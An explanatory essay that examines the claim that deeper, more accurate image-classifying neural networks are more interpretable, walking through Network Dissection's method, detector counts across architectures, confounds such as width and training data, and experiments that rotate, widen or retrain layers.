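# Are Deeper and More Accurate Neural Networks More Interpretable?

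## What it means for a deeper or more accurate network to be more interpretable

A neural network learns a task from examples. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network gives the right answers, but nobody specifies what each number is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out. For networks that classify images, they often study single internal components and test whether a person can recognise what each one responds to, such as dogs, stripes or the colour red.

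In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) at MIT ranked four well-known image classifier designs by how many recognisable concepts their components matched. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and they concluded that "deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability". They also found that networks with more object-matching components tended to supply better features for a new task. They hedged both claims, and on the project's web page they call interpretable components "just a hint" that deep networks may not be completely opaque.

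If the claims hold in general, making a network deeper and more accurate also makes it more interpretable without extra work. But Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later argued in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that designers have to optimise for interpretability explicitly, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with different methods and newer models. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it arises because "deeper", "accurate" and "interpretable" can each mean several things.

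### Layers, units and representations

A simple hypothetical classifier sorts photographs into dogs and cars. It processes each photograph through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A layer consists of units. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images in 2017, a unit applies a small template of weights at every position of its input. This produces a grid of numbers, called the unit's activation map, with high values wherever the template fits. In other kinds of network, a unit may be a single neuron that outputs a single number.

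Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has four units, A to D, each with a 7-by-7 activation map. For a photograph of a dog on a red rug, unit A's map has high values over the dog, and unit B's has high values over the rug. Unit C's map stays near zero because the unit responds to wheels. Unit D's map has high values over the dog's ears, but in other photographs its values are just as high over headlights. A final step turns the four maps into the answer "dog".

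The layer's representation of the photograph is the vector of all these outputs, 4 × 49 = 196 numbers. Averaging each map gives a shorter vector with one number per unit, perhaps (6, 4, 0, 3). "Dog", "red" and "wheel" are concepts, which are human labels that a researcher can test a unit or a whole representation against.

### Depth and accuracy

Network depth is the number of layers in a network, and layer position is how far a given layer lies from the input. People use "deep" for both. Bau and colleagues examined AlexNet layer by layer and found mostly colours and textures near the input and more objects and parts in the fifth and last convolutional layer. This finding is about layer position within one network, so it does not show whether a network with more layers would be more interpretable. Comparisons between networks can also mix the two. Bau and colleagues ranked designs using the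 last convolutional layer of each, where they found the most matches, so they also measured the deeper networks farther from the input.

Accuracy usually means the share of correct answers on the task the network was trained on. Zimmermann and colleagues used it in this sense. Their nine models score from about 60% to about 85% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

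The 2017 claim about accuracy uses the word in a different sense. Bau and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on the representation at its highest convolutional layer. The classifier had to recognise what people in photographs were doing, a task the networks had not been trained on. Researchers call a classifier used this way a linear probe. It only computes weighted sums of its inputs, so its score mostly reflects how easy the representation makes it to predict the labels. In the toy network, a probe for "indoors" might rely on unit B, the rug unit, though rugs are of little use for the original task of telling dogs from cars. A network can therefore be good at its own task but provide poor features for another.

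A narrower sense applies to single units. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) measured the whole network's accuracy on only the inputs that activated a given unit. In a scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for units that fitted a human description better (a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). In a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. Mu and Andreas attributed the reversal to the shallow descriptions available for the language network. One unit, for example, was active when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence and not in the second. A unit that such a rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut in the data. Ease of description and usefulness are separate properties, and whether they go together can depend on the choice of concepts.

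### What the measures ask

Network dissection, the method used in the 2017 study, tests whether a unit matches a label by comparing the areas where the unit is most active with regions that people have outlined and named. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If unit A's most active area covers 10 cells, the dog covers 12, and they share 6, together they cover 16 cells and the IoU is 6/16, or about 0.38. The real method adds up the shared areas and the total areas over a whole collection of images before dividing. A unit whose IoU passes a threshold counts as a detector for the concept.

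The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches, so two units that match dog add only one to the count. The toy layer has three unique detectors, for dog, red and wheel, and unit D matches nothing. The detector ratio is the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units, which here is 3/4, or 0.75. The ratio matters because a layer with 2,000 units has many more chances to match a concept than a layer with 200.

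Other researchers test whether the representation as a whole, rather than any single unit, groups images by concepts that people have words for. They cluster images with similar representations and then try to predict an image's cluster from its concept labels. This is called reverse probing because an ordinary probe predicts labels from the representation. The score is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

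Researchers can also measure interpretability by testing people. In a forced-choice task, a person sees example images for a unit and then picks which of two new images activates it strongly. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Because these experiments are slow and expensive, researchers developed the machine interpretability score, an automated estimate of how well people would do on the task.

These measures could disagree about the same unit. Mu and Andreas found a unit that responded to vertical rails, whether on a cradle, a bus or a fire escape. Their collection of labels had no entry for vertical rails, so the unit scores badly when matched with any single label. A person shown a few examples might recognize the pattern at once.

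### Superposition and the choice of basis

Reading a representation one unit at a time means choosing a basis, a set of directions along which to read the vector. We could also read the toy layer along "A plus B" and "A minus B" without losing information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. If we apply any invertible transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, the model gives exactly the same answers, even though each number in the embeddings now means something different.

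The usual reason for still expecting single units to mean something is that most layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, for instance setting negative values to zero. This singles out the units' own directions, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Features are then more likely to line up with units during training, but nothing guarantees that they will.

Before 2017 the standard view was that single units have no special meaning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that units in the higher layers were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Judged by eye, the images that most strongly activated a unit had no clearer a common theme than those that most strongly activated a random combination. If so, a count of interpretable units would not measure anything specific to the units, since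 any other basis would give a similar count. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a representation at random, and the number of unique detectors fell sharply. That result is the main reason to take counts of units seriously.

Even where units are special, one unit may respond to several unrelated things, as unit D does with ears and headlights. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network given five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a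 pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm when features seldom occur together.

The best argument for expecting larger networks to be more interpretable comes from superposition. As Zimmermann and colleagues describe it, a network with more units can give each feature its own unit, so its units should become less ambiguous. This works only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of units, which isn't guaranteed. A larger network may learn more features and still represent just as many per unit.

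Superposition is also a reason to read representations in another basis. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained to rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Colin and colleagues trained one for each of their six networks, with ten times as many features as the layer has units (7,680 features in most cases) and at most 38 of them active at a time. A network's units could plausibly be hard to interpret while its dictionary features are easy to interpret, or the reverse.

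### The belief that accuracy costs interpretability

Another old expectation, that more accurate kinds of model are less interpretable, contradicts the 2017 claim. The statistician Breiman (2001) listed "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy" among the important lessons of the machine learning of his day. A recent review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still describes this as a general trend, with rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the interpretable end and deep networks at the accurate end.

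Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She reprints a well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and points out that it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

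For tabular data, much of the evidence supports her view. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) systematically reviews studies that compare neural networks with models that add up a separate curve for each input variable. Neither kind was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets, but their advantage narrowed over the years. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a case from the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, where a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. But in 16 biopharmaceutical tasks described in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), the opaque models were slightly more accurate.

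That argument compares different kinds of model, so its outcome settles little here. In it, an interpretable model is usually one simple enough for a person to follow from input to answer, and nobody can follow AlexNet or ResNet in that way. Even if neural networks beat decision trees on every dataset, we would still not know whether a 152-layer network has more recognisable units than a 16-layer one.

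In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies small networks that imitate decision trees and notes that very different internal scoring functions can produce the same final classifications. Networks with near-perfect accuracy can therefore differ greatly in their internal scoring functions.

### Testable forms of the claim

"Deeper and more accurate networks are more interpretable" can mean at least four things that one could check:

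- Across architectures: among networks of different designs, those with more layers or higher accuracy score higher. This is the form of the 2017 claim. ResNet differs from AlexNet in much besides its number of layers, including how many units the last convolutional layer has, so a difference in score does not by itself implicate depth.
- Across training runs: the design stays fixed, the researcher changes one ingredient of training or only the random starting weights, and interpretability and accuracy rise and fall together. This comes closest to a proper experiment.
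- Across layers: within one network, layers farther from the input score higher. This concerns layer position only.
- Across units: within one network, the more interpretable units are the ones that go with correct answers, as Mu and Andreas found for scenes and did not find for sentences.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, interpretable units could be the useful ones inside every network, even if the most accurate networks had the fewest of them.

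Comparisons across architectures usually involve a handful of networks and use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which measures how well two rankings of the networks agree, such as one by accuracy and one by interpretability. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four networks have only 24 possible orders, so the probability of perfect agreement by chance is 1 in 24, and the probability of either perfect agreement or perfect reversal is 1 in 12. If the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring networks, ρ is 0.8, and the probability of a value at least that high by chance is 1 in 6.

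Colin and colleagues compared six networks on segmentation accuracy (how well a network's features serve to outline the objects in a picture) and on how well people's descriptions fitted those features. The correlation looks strong (ρ = −0.77), but with only six networks, unrelated rankings would produce one at least as strong about 7% of the time (p = 0.072). Another correlation in their results, ρ = 0.82, only just passes the usual 5% threshold. They conclude that interpretability and task performance are uncorrelated. However, all six of their correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, while the three for a perceptual grouping task are close to zero. These correlations all come from the same six networks, so they hardly count as separate confirmations, and the sample is too small to distinguish a moderate trade-off from no relation.

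## Counting concept detectors across architectures

Bau and colleagues based their 2017 claim about depth on comparing how many different concepts the units in each network's last convolutional layer matched. Depth is only one possible reason for a higher count, so to judge the claim we need to know what raises the count.

### How network dissection scores a unit

The method needs images with labels that show where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one, which they named Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). In a conference talk, they put its size at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. Most labels outline the exact region a concept occupies, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software assigned each pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg"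 and "black".

Broden's six categories range in size from 584 objects to 11 colours, with 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 32 materials in between. (These figures add up to 1,376, more than the stated total, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category.) Because the method counts different concepts, a layer full of colour units can score at most 11, while a layer of object units could in principle score hundreds.

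For a single unit, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every location in every image. In symbols, P(a > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. Every pixel that reaches T belongs to the unit's active region.
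4. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the active region with the labelled region, for every concept in Broden.
5. Call the unit a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04, and give it the label of that one concept.

The threshold in the second step is strict. A unit with a 7-by-7 map produces about 3.1 million activations across Broden, and only about 15,500 of them pass. That is one location for every four images, so the unit has no active region in at least three-quarters of the images.

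The formula for the fourth step is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

where M(k, x) is the active region of unit k in image x, L(c, x) is the region of that image with label c, and the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. The sums cover only images with at least one label from the same category as c. Otherwise a unit for stripes would lose points for every striped shirt in a photograph that nobody had labelled for texture.

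Suppose Broden had only four images, and we test one unit against the concept "dog":

| Image | Dog pixels | Active pixels | Shared | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing the camera | 3,000 | 800 | 700 | 3,100 |
| Dog asleep | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Cat on a sofa | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Close-up of a dog | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 6,500 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 6,900 |

The IoU is 1,200/6,900, or about 0.17, which is well above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though it misses one dog completely and also responds to a cat. With the same 1,600 active pixels, an overlap of only 312 would be enough, and about four-fifths of the active region would then fall on something else. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the totals but not the order of the networks.

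Online raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images for a unit, with its most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the images. Raters had found 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the labels people had written. So most of the labels are reasonable, but the comparison between architectures assumes that they are equally good in ResNet, and this check covered only AlexNet.

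### The ranking and the number of layers

In 2017, the order from most to least interpretable was ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, added DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier ones. DenseNet came second, behind ResNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated that deeper architectures seem more interpretable, and noted that layers differ in structure between architectures.

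Both papers present the totals as bar charts. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives exact numbers of object concepts for ResNet and AlexNet, the top and bottom of the ranking. After training on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, ResNet's last layer matched 84 different objects and AlexNet's matched 40. After training on ImageNet, the figures were 75 and 21.

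The cause is harder to identify. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of workshop slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, gives the years, layer counts and error rates in the table below. The last column lists the usual widths of these designs.

| Design | Year | Layers | Error | Units in last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 | 15.3% | 256 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 8.5% | 512 |
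| GoogLeNet | 2015 | 22 | 7.8% | 1,024 |
| ResNet-152 | 2016 | over 100 | 4.4% | 2,048 |

(AlexNet's figure leaves out its three final layers, which are not convolutional. Including them would not change the order.)

The four designs fall in the same order in every column. So even if the detector counts had followed that order exactly, we could not have separated the effect of depth from that of width, accuracy, or anything else that changed in network design between 2012 and 2016.

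The number of unique detectors does not always rise with depth. GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16, more accurate and twice as wide, yet it has fewer unique detectors. Without DenseNet, the rank correlation between depth and count is 0.8, which is weak evidence with only four networks. The DenseNet that Zhou and colleagues used has 161 layers, more than ResNet-152, but fewer unique detectors. Including it leaves the correlation at 0.8, and 8 of the 120 possible orderings of five networks (about 7%) would give a correlation at least that high. Depth still separates the networks coarsely, since the two with more than 150 layers have more unique detectors than the three with 22 or fewer.

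GoogLeNet's place in the ranking is also less certain than it looks. The 2017 chart appears to list the networks from highest count to lowest. If so, VGG has more detectors than GoogLeNet when both are trained on Places, but fewer when both are trained on ImageNet. Among the ImageNet networks, the counts would then follow depth perfectly, as well as width, accuracy and year.

On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show the best-matching units for five objects in networks trained on Places. GoogLeNet's best unit has a higher IoU than VGG's for house (0.137 against 0.070), train (0.145 against 0.126), plant (0.139 against 0.086) and airplane (0.164 against 0.150), and the two are nearly equal for dog. VGG's best units are all in its last layer, while GoogLeNet's are in an earlier part of the network for every object except train. The ranking uses only the last convolutional layer, so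 it leaves those earlier units out. Five objects picked for display are not a fair sample, but they suggest that the ranking may undercount GoogLeNet's detectors.

The count doesn't reflect how good each match is. VGG's best house unit, with an IoU of 0.070, can add as much to the total as ResNet's best train unit, with an IoU of 0.293. Within ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of units that detect an object and the average IoU of those units (r = 0.08).

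Small differences between networks also depend on the software. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, enlarges the activation maps differently and gives slightly different results. This discrepancy could hardly close the gap between AlexNet and ResNet, but it is a reason to compare only counts from the same code.

### Count against ratio

Width is the easiest confound in the table to examine. Zhou and colleagues also report each network's detector ratio, which is highest for VGG. They still prefer the count because they think it better reflects the range of concepts in a network, but they concede that it "might favor large networks". Bau and colleagues had earlier modified AlexNet by tripling the width of its last convolutional layer and changing the layers after it. The modified network had more unique detectors at almost the same accuracy.

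The workshop paper's object counts show how much the choice matters. The last two columns below divide these counts by the number of units, 256 for AlexNet and 2,048 for ResNet.

| Network and training data | Units that detect an object | Different objects | Detector ratio | Share of units that detect an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 0.08 | 19% |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 0.16 | 32% |
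| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 0.04 | 42% |
| ResNet-152, Places | 774 | 84 | 0.04 | 38% |

When both networks are trained on Places, ResNet detects about twice as many different objects as AlexNet, but AlexNet detects almost four times as many per unit because its units duplicate one another much less. ResNet has about nine units for every object it detects, compared with two for AlexNet.

Dividing the number of different concepts a layer detects by its number of units overcorrects for width. Suppose that in each of two layers, a quarter of the units are concept detectors, and each detector matches a random one of the same 100 concepts. A layer with 256 units has 64 detectors, which on average cover 100 × (1 − 0.99^64), or about 47, different concepts. A layer with 2,048 units has 512 detectors, which cover about 99. The wide layer detects about twice as many concepts but has a lower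 ratio of concepts to units (0.05 compared with 0.19), although a unit picked at random is just as likely to be a detector in either layer.

The last column of the table gives the share of units that detect any object, which would be equal for those two layers. This share is also the chance that a randomly picked unit detects an object, which a researcher would want to know before trying to interpret one. ResNet leads AlexNet on this measure too, by 38% to 32% after training on Places and by 42% to 19% after training on ImageNet. Width therefore doesn't fully explain ResNet's advantage, though on Places the advantage shrinks from a factor of two to a factor of 1.2. These figures cover only object detectors in two architectures, which isn't enough to re-rank all five architectures.

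### Places against ImageNet

The two AlexNet networks have the same layers, so depth cannot explain the differences between their rows. Training on Places instead of ImageNet nearly doubled the number of different objects detected, from 21 to 40. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in general. They suggest that because a scene consists of several objects, a network that has to tell a kitchen from a living room may benefit from detecting ovens and sofas, even without labels for them.

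The amount of data is probably not the cause. Bau and colleagues used two versions of Places: Places205, which has 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365, which has 1.6 million images in 365. On the project page, they rank Places365 first, then Places205, then ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images. VGG may be an exception, since the chart lists its Places205 version ahead of its Places365 version.

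ResNet trained on Places detects more different objects than ResNet trained on ImageNet (84 against 75), but fewer of its units detect an object (774 against 858). Zhou and colleagues found that dog detectors were the most common kind in networks trained on ImageNet, which contains many breeds of dog. A hundred dog detectors would add only one to the count of unique detectors, so that count favours Places.

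Some of the advantage of Places may also come from Broden's vocabulary, though neither paper tests this. All of Broden's scene labels and many of its object labels come from ADE, a dataset made for segmenting scenes into their parts. A network trained on scenes is likely to learn things that ADE's labellers named, while an ImageNet network could have a detector for a particular breed of dog that is counted only as a "dog" detector.

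### Unique detectors and transfer accuracy

For the 2017 claim about accuracy, Bau and colleagues plotted each network's number of unique object detectors against the accuracy of its linear probe on action40, a dataset of people performing different actions. The two rose together, but the researchers did not report a correlation coefficient.

In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on three more datasets, indoor67 and sun397 for scenes and caltech256 for objects. They again found a positive correlation and suggested that training tasks that produce more concept detectors may also produce better features.

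Both plots combine supervised networks, which learned from labels that people supplied, with self-supervised networks, which learned from tasks that need no such labels, such as colouring in grey photographs or reassembling cut-up images. The self-supervised networks had few object detectors and their features transferred much less well, so the points form two separate clusters, as Bau and colleagues point out.

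The number of object detectors and accuracy can be strongly correlated across two groups of networks even when they are uncorrelated within each group. For example, four self-supervised networks could have 5 or 15 detectors and an accuracy of 20% or 30%, while four supervised networks have 45 or 55 detectors and an accuracy of 60% or 70%, with one network for each combination within a group. The correlation would be 0 within each group but 0.94 across all eight networks, entirely because of the difference between the groups.

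There may well be some correlation within the real clusters, but neither paper reports one. The groups also differ in architecture, since the self-supervised networks in the 2017 paper all use AlexNet or something close to it, while the supervised group includes VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Self-supervised networks also had many texture detectors, which a count of object detectors leaves out. The colouring network, which saw only grey images, had almost no colour detectors, and Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that units represent whatever the training task requires. On that view, supervision could produce more object detectors and better transfer without either causing the other.

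Width could have the same effect within the supervised group. A layer with 2,048 units has more chances to match an object than one with 256, and it also gives the linear classifier more inputs. One would then expect wide networks to have more concept detectors and higher accuracy even if recognisable units were no more useful than the rest.

Two of the networks avoid most of these problems because both are ResNet-152 and differ only in their training data. The one trained on ImageNet has fewer unique object detectors than the one trained on Places (75 against 84 in the workshop paper's count). Yet it gave the best features of all the networks on action40, and Zhou and colleagues report the same exception on object-centred data in the extended study. Networks trained on Places did better on the two scene datasets, while those trained on ImageNet did better on caltech256.

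Bau and colleagues hypothesize that a network's accuracy on a new task depends on which concepts it has detectors for, as well as how many. In the workshop paper's example, the classifier built on the ImageNet version of ResNet gave its three largest weights for the action "walking the dog" to two dog detectors and a person detector. For the scene "picnic area", the Places version relied on detectors for plants, grass and fences. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the general claim, because if the fit between concepts and task decides the result, a higher count does not by itself predict better features. The Places version had more detectors but worse features on action40 and on object-centred data, while the networks trained on Places did better on scenes.

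### Newer architectures

Adding DenseNet, the most recent design in these rankings, did not change the order of the other four. This gives some support to the ranking, but not to the idea that depth causes it. On their project page, Bau and colleagues point to a 2020 article in which they updated the method, but that article is about the causal role of individual units.

All five designs are convolutional networks, so the ranking does not cover vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The method could in principle handle them, because a unit's outputs for all the patches form a grid like an activation map. Newer ways of labelling units use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so they don't need hand-drawn outlines. Their detector counts would use a different vocabulary and cut-off, so they could not simply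 extend the 2017 list. Zimmermann et al. and Colin et al. included newer networks in their comparisons, but they tested how well people could understand the units or features rather than how well these matched Broden.

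## Experiments that change one property of a network

The architectures in the 2017 ranking differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show why some have more unique detectors. Changing one property, retraining the network and counting the detectors again can give better evidence of that property's effect, provided the count changes by more than it varies between random starts.

Researchers can set the number of layers or units directly, but they can change accuracy only by changing something else, such as the data or the length of training. One experiment avoids this problem by holding accuracy fixed and changing the interpretability of the units.

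### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and, at every position of the activation maps, multiplied the outputs of its 256 units by a random orthogonal matrix Q. This rotates the vector of outputs without changing any lengths or angles, and makes each new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If most directions in the representation corresponded to some concept, the rotated layer would have matched different concepts, but about as many of them.

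The number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number dropped in both, but more in the Places365 network, which started with more detectors.

The rotation does not affect what the network can compute, because the next layer can undo it. Write f(x) for the layer's output on image x and g for the rest of the network, so that the answer is g(f(x)). An orthogonal matrix has the property that QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is its transpose and I leaves every vector unchanged. Now replace g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). On the rotated representation, the new network computes

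g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)),

which is the original answer for every image.

An example with two units shows both effects. Suppose a dog unit outputs 6, a rug unit outputs 4, and the next layer computes 2 × dog − rug = 8. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees replaces them with (6 + 4)/√2 ≈ 7.07 and (4 − 6)/√2 ≈ −1.41. The next layer still gets 8 if its weights change from 2 and −1 to about 0.71 and −2.12. But the first new unit would also output 7.07 if the original outputs were 10 for dog and 0 for rug, or the reverse, so neither label fits it well.

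Zhou and colleagues tested whether training finds suitable weights after a rotation, using an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365. They froze the network up to the pooling step after the last convolutional layer, reset the three layers that follow, and retrained those three with and without a random rotation between the frozen and retrained layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

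Accuracy therefore does not determine how interpretable the units are, because two networks can give identical answers while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. Accurate networks could still have more detectors on average because of how they learn. Bau and colleagues imposed the rotation after training, and ordinary training, which applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, may seldom produce a layer like the rotated one.

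The experiment may also explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who judged by eye, saw no difference between units and random combinations of them in 2013. Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction look as consistent as those for a real unit. The rotated direction matches the concept less well, but this shows up only in the IoU over the whole dataset.

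Changing the basis can destroy detectors, but it can also produce many if the new basis is well chosen. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) describes a method that learns a set of directions for reading a trained network. Of the 512 directions learned for a ResNet18, 407 passed network dissection's cut-off of 0.04, and together they matched 269 different concepts, 165 of them scenes. The number of detectors therefore depends on the basis as well as the network, and comparisons between architectures have nearly always used single units as the basis.

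### Widening a layer

Bau and colleagues tested width by tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and training the new network on Places365. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but it had many more unique detectors and more detectors in total. Zhou and colleagues then also tripled every earlier convolutional layer except the first. That network was about half a percentage point more accurate than the standard one and had many more unique detectors.

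Both wide networks also lack AlexNet's fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Instead, they average each activation map and pass the averages directly to the final classification. This change could itself encourage units to respond to whole objects, and neither paper reports a network that uses this averaging with the original 256 units. Bau and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

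Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only so many concepts help with classifying scenes. Detectors that duplicate each other's concepts would also produce a plateau. In the earlier example, where each detector matches a random one of the same 100 concepts, widening the layer from 256 to 768 units would add about 38 concepts, but widening it from 1,024 to 2,048 would add only about 7, even though the units are equally interpretable at every width.

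Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, found direct evidence that wide networks contain many superfluous units. They trained the same architectures at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. In each network, they counted the units they could remove without changing many of the network's answers, and the units whose outputs they could reconstruct from other units in the layer. With two exceptions, doubling the width more than doubled each count.

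They also checked whether the units of wide networks were harder to interpret. For each unit, they generated an image that activates it strongly, and treated smoother images as more interpretable. They compared ResNet18s whose widths differed by a factor of sixteen, and Inception-v3 networks whose widths differed by a factor of four. Smoothness differed between narrow and wide networks in many layers, but neither had consistently smoother images. Smoothness is a crude measure of whether a person can recognise what an image shows, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that widening a network makes a typical unit easier to interpret.

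Given these results, a deep, wide network such as ResNet-152 should place above a shallow, narrow one such as AlexNet in the 2017 ranking even if depth has no effect. Comparing ResNet-152 with the 2,048-unit AlexNet would be fairer, but neither paper discusses that comparison.

### Batch normalization, dropout and random starts

Bau and colleagues also trained several versions of AlexNet on Places205 with the same architecture. Three differed only in their random starting weights. In another, they removed dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In the last, they added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's outputs to a standard mean and spread over each batch of training images.

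| Version of AlexNet | Accuracy on Places205 | Detectors compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| New random starts (three networks) | 50.0% | About the same number |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalization | 50.5% | Significantly fewer |

The similar detector counts from different random starts suggest that the other two effects are more than noise, though Bau and colleagues trained only one network for each. Removing dropout lowered both accuracy and the number of object detectors, which fits the 2017 claim. Adding batch normalization produced the most accurate network in the table but eliminated a large share of the detectors, which conflicts with the claim. Accuracy varies by only 1.3 points across the table, so these results are weak evidence about networks that are 20 points apart.

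Bau and colleagues suspect, but do not test, that batch normalization makes it easy for a network to rotate its representations during training, with an effect like that of the random rotation. Standard batch normalization treats each unit separately, so any rotation would have to come from the weights. The effect can't always be decisive, because ResNet-152 and DenseNet use batch normalization throughout and still have the most unique detectors in the ranking. Either something else in those designs more than compensates for the harm, or batch normalization does less harm there than in AlexNet.

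Newer experiments also suggest that the effect of a training choice depends on the architecture. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, trained VGG-13, ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks on a subset of ImageNet and used no concept labels. For each unit in the second-to-last layer, they took the 50 images that activated it most strongly and used another network to turn each image into a vector. A unit's clarity is the average similarity between these vectors. To measure polysemanticity, the extent to which a unit responds to several unrelated things, they split its images into two clusters and calculated how much the clusters differed. Redundancy is how closely units resemble their nearest match in the layer. Paid participants' judgements correlated with the computed scores at above 0.74.

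Dropout made the VGG units clearer but more redundant, and hardly affected the ResNets. Penalizing the layer's total activity made units clearer, less redundant and less polysemantic in almost every case. Changing how the training images were cropped, rotated and sharpened produced no clear trend. Training the networks to tell many classes apart, instead of only animals from objects, made units clearer and less redundant but more polysemantic.

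### Interpretability during training

Accuracy changes most during training. Bau and colleagues measured their original AlexNet at many points in training and found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through Places205. Zhou and colleagues plotted accuracy alongside the number of detectors, and both grew during training. Some units settled early, including one that matched snowy mountains by step 2,446. Others changed what they matched, including two that first matched roads and later matched cars and airplanes.

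This is the clearest case of accuracy and interpretability rising together with the architecture and data fixed, but it supports only a modest conclusion. An untrained network has learned neither the task nor the concepts, so almost any useful property would increase early in training, whereas the 2017 claim is about differences between fully trained networks.

Zhou and colleagues took trained networks and continued training them on a different dataset. A network moved from Places to ImageNet reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet as one trained there from the start, while its number of unique object detectors slowly fell. When a network was moved from ImageNet to Places, the number first dropped and then rose. In each case, a little over half of the units kept their concept. The number of detectors moved towards the level typical of the new dataset, even when that meant it fell while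 performance on the new task improved.

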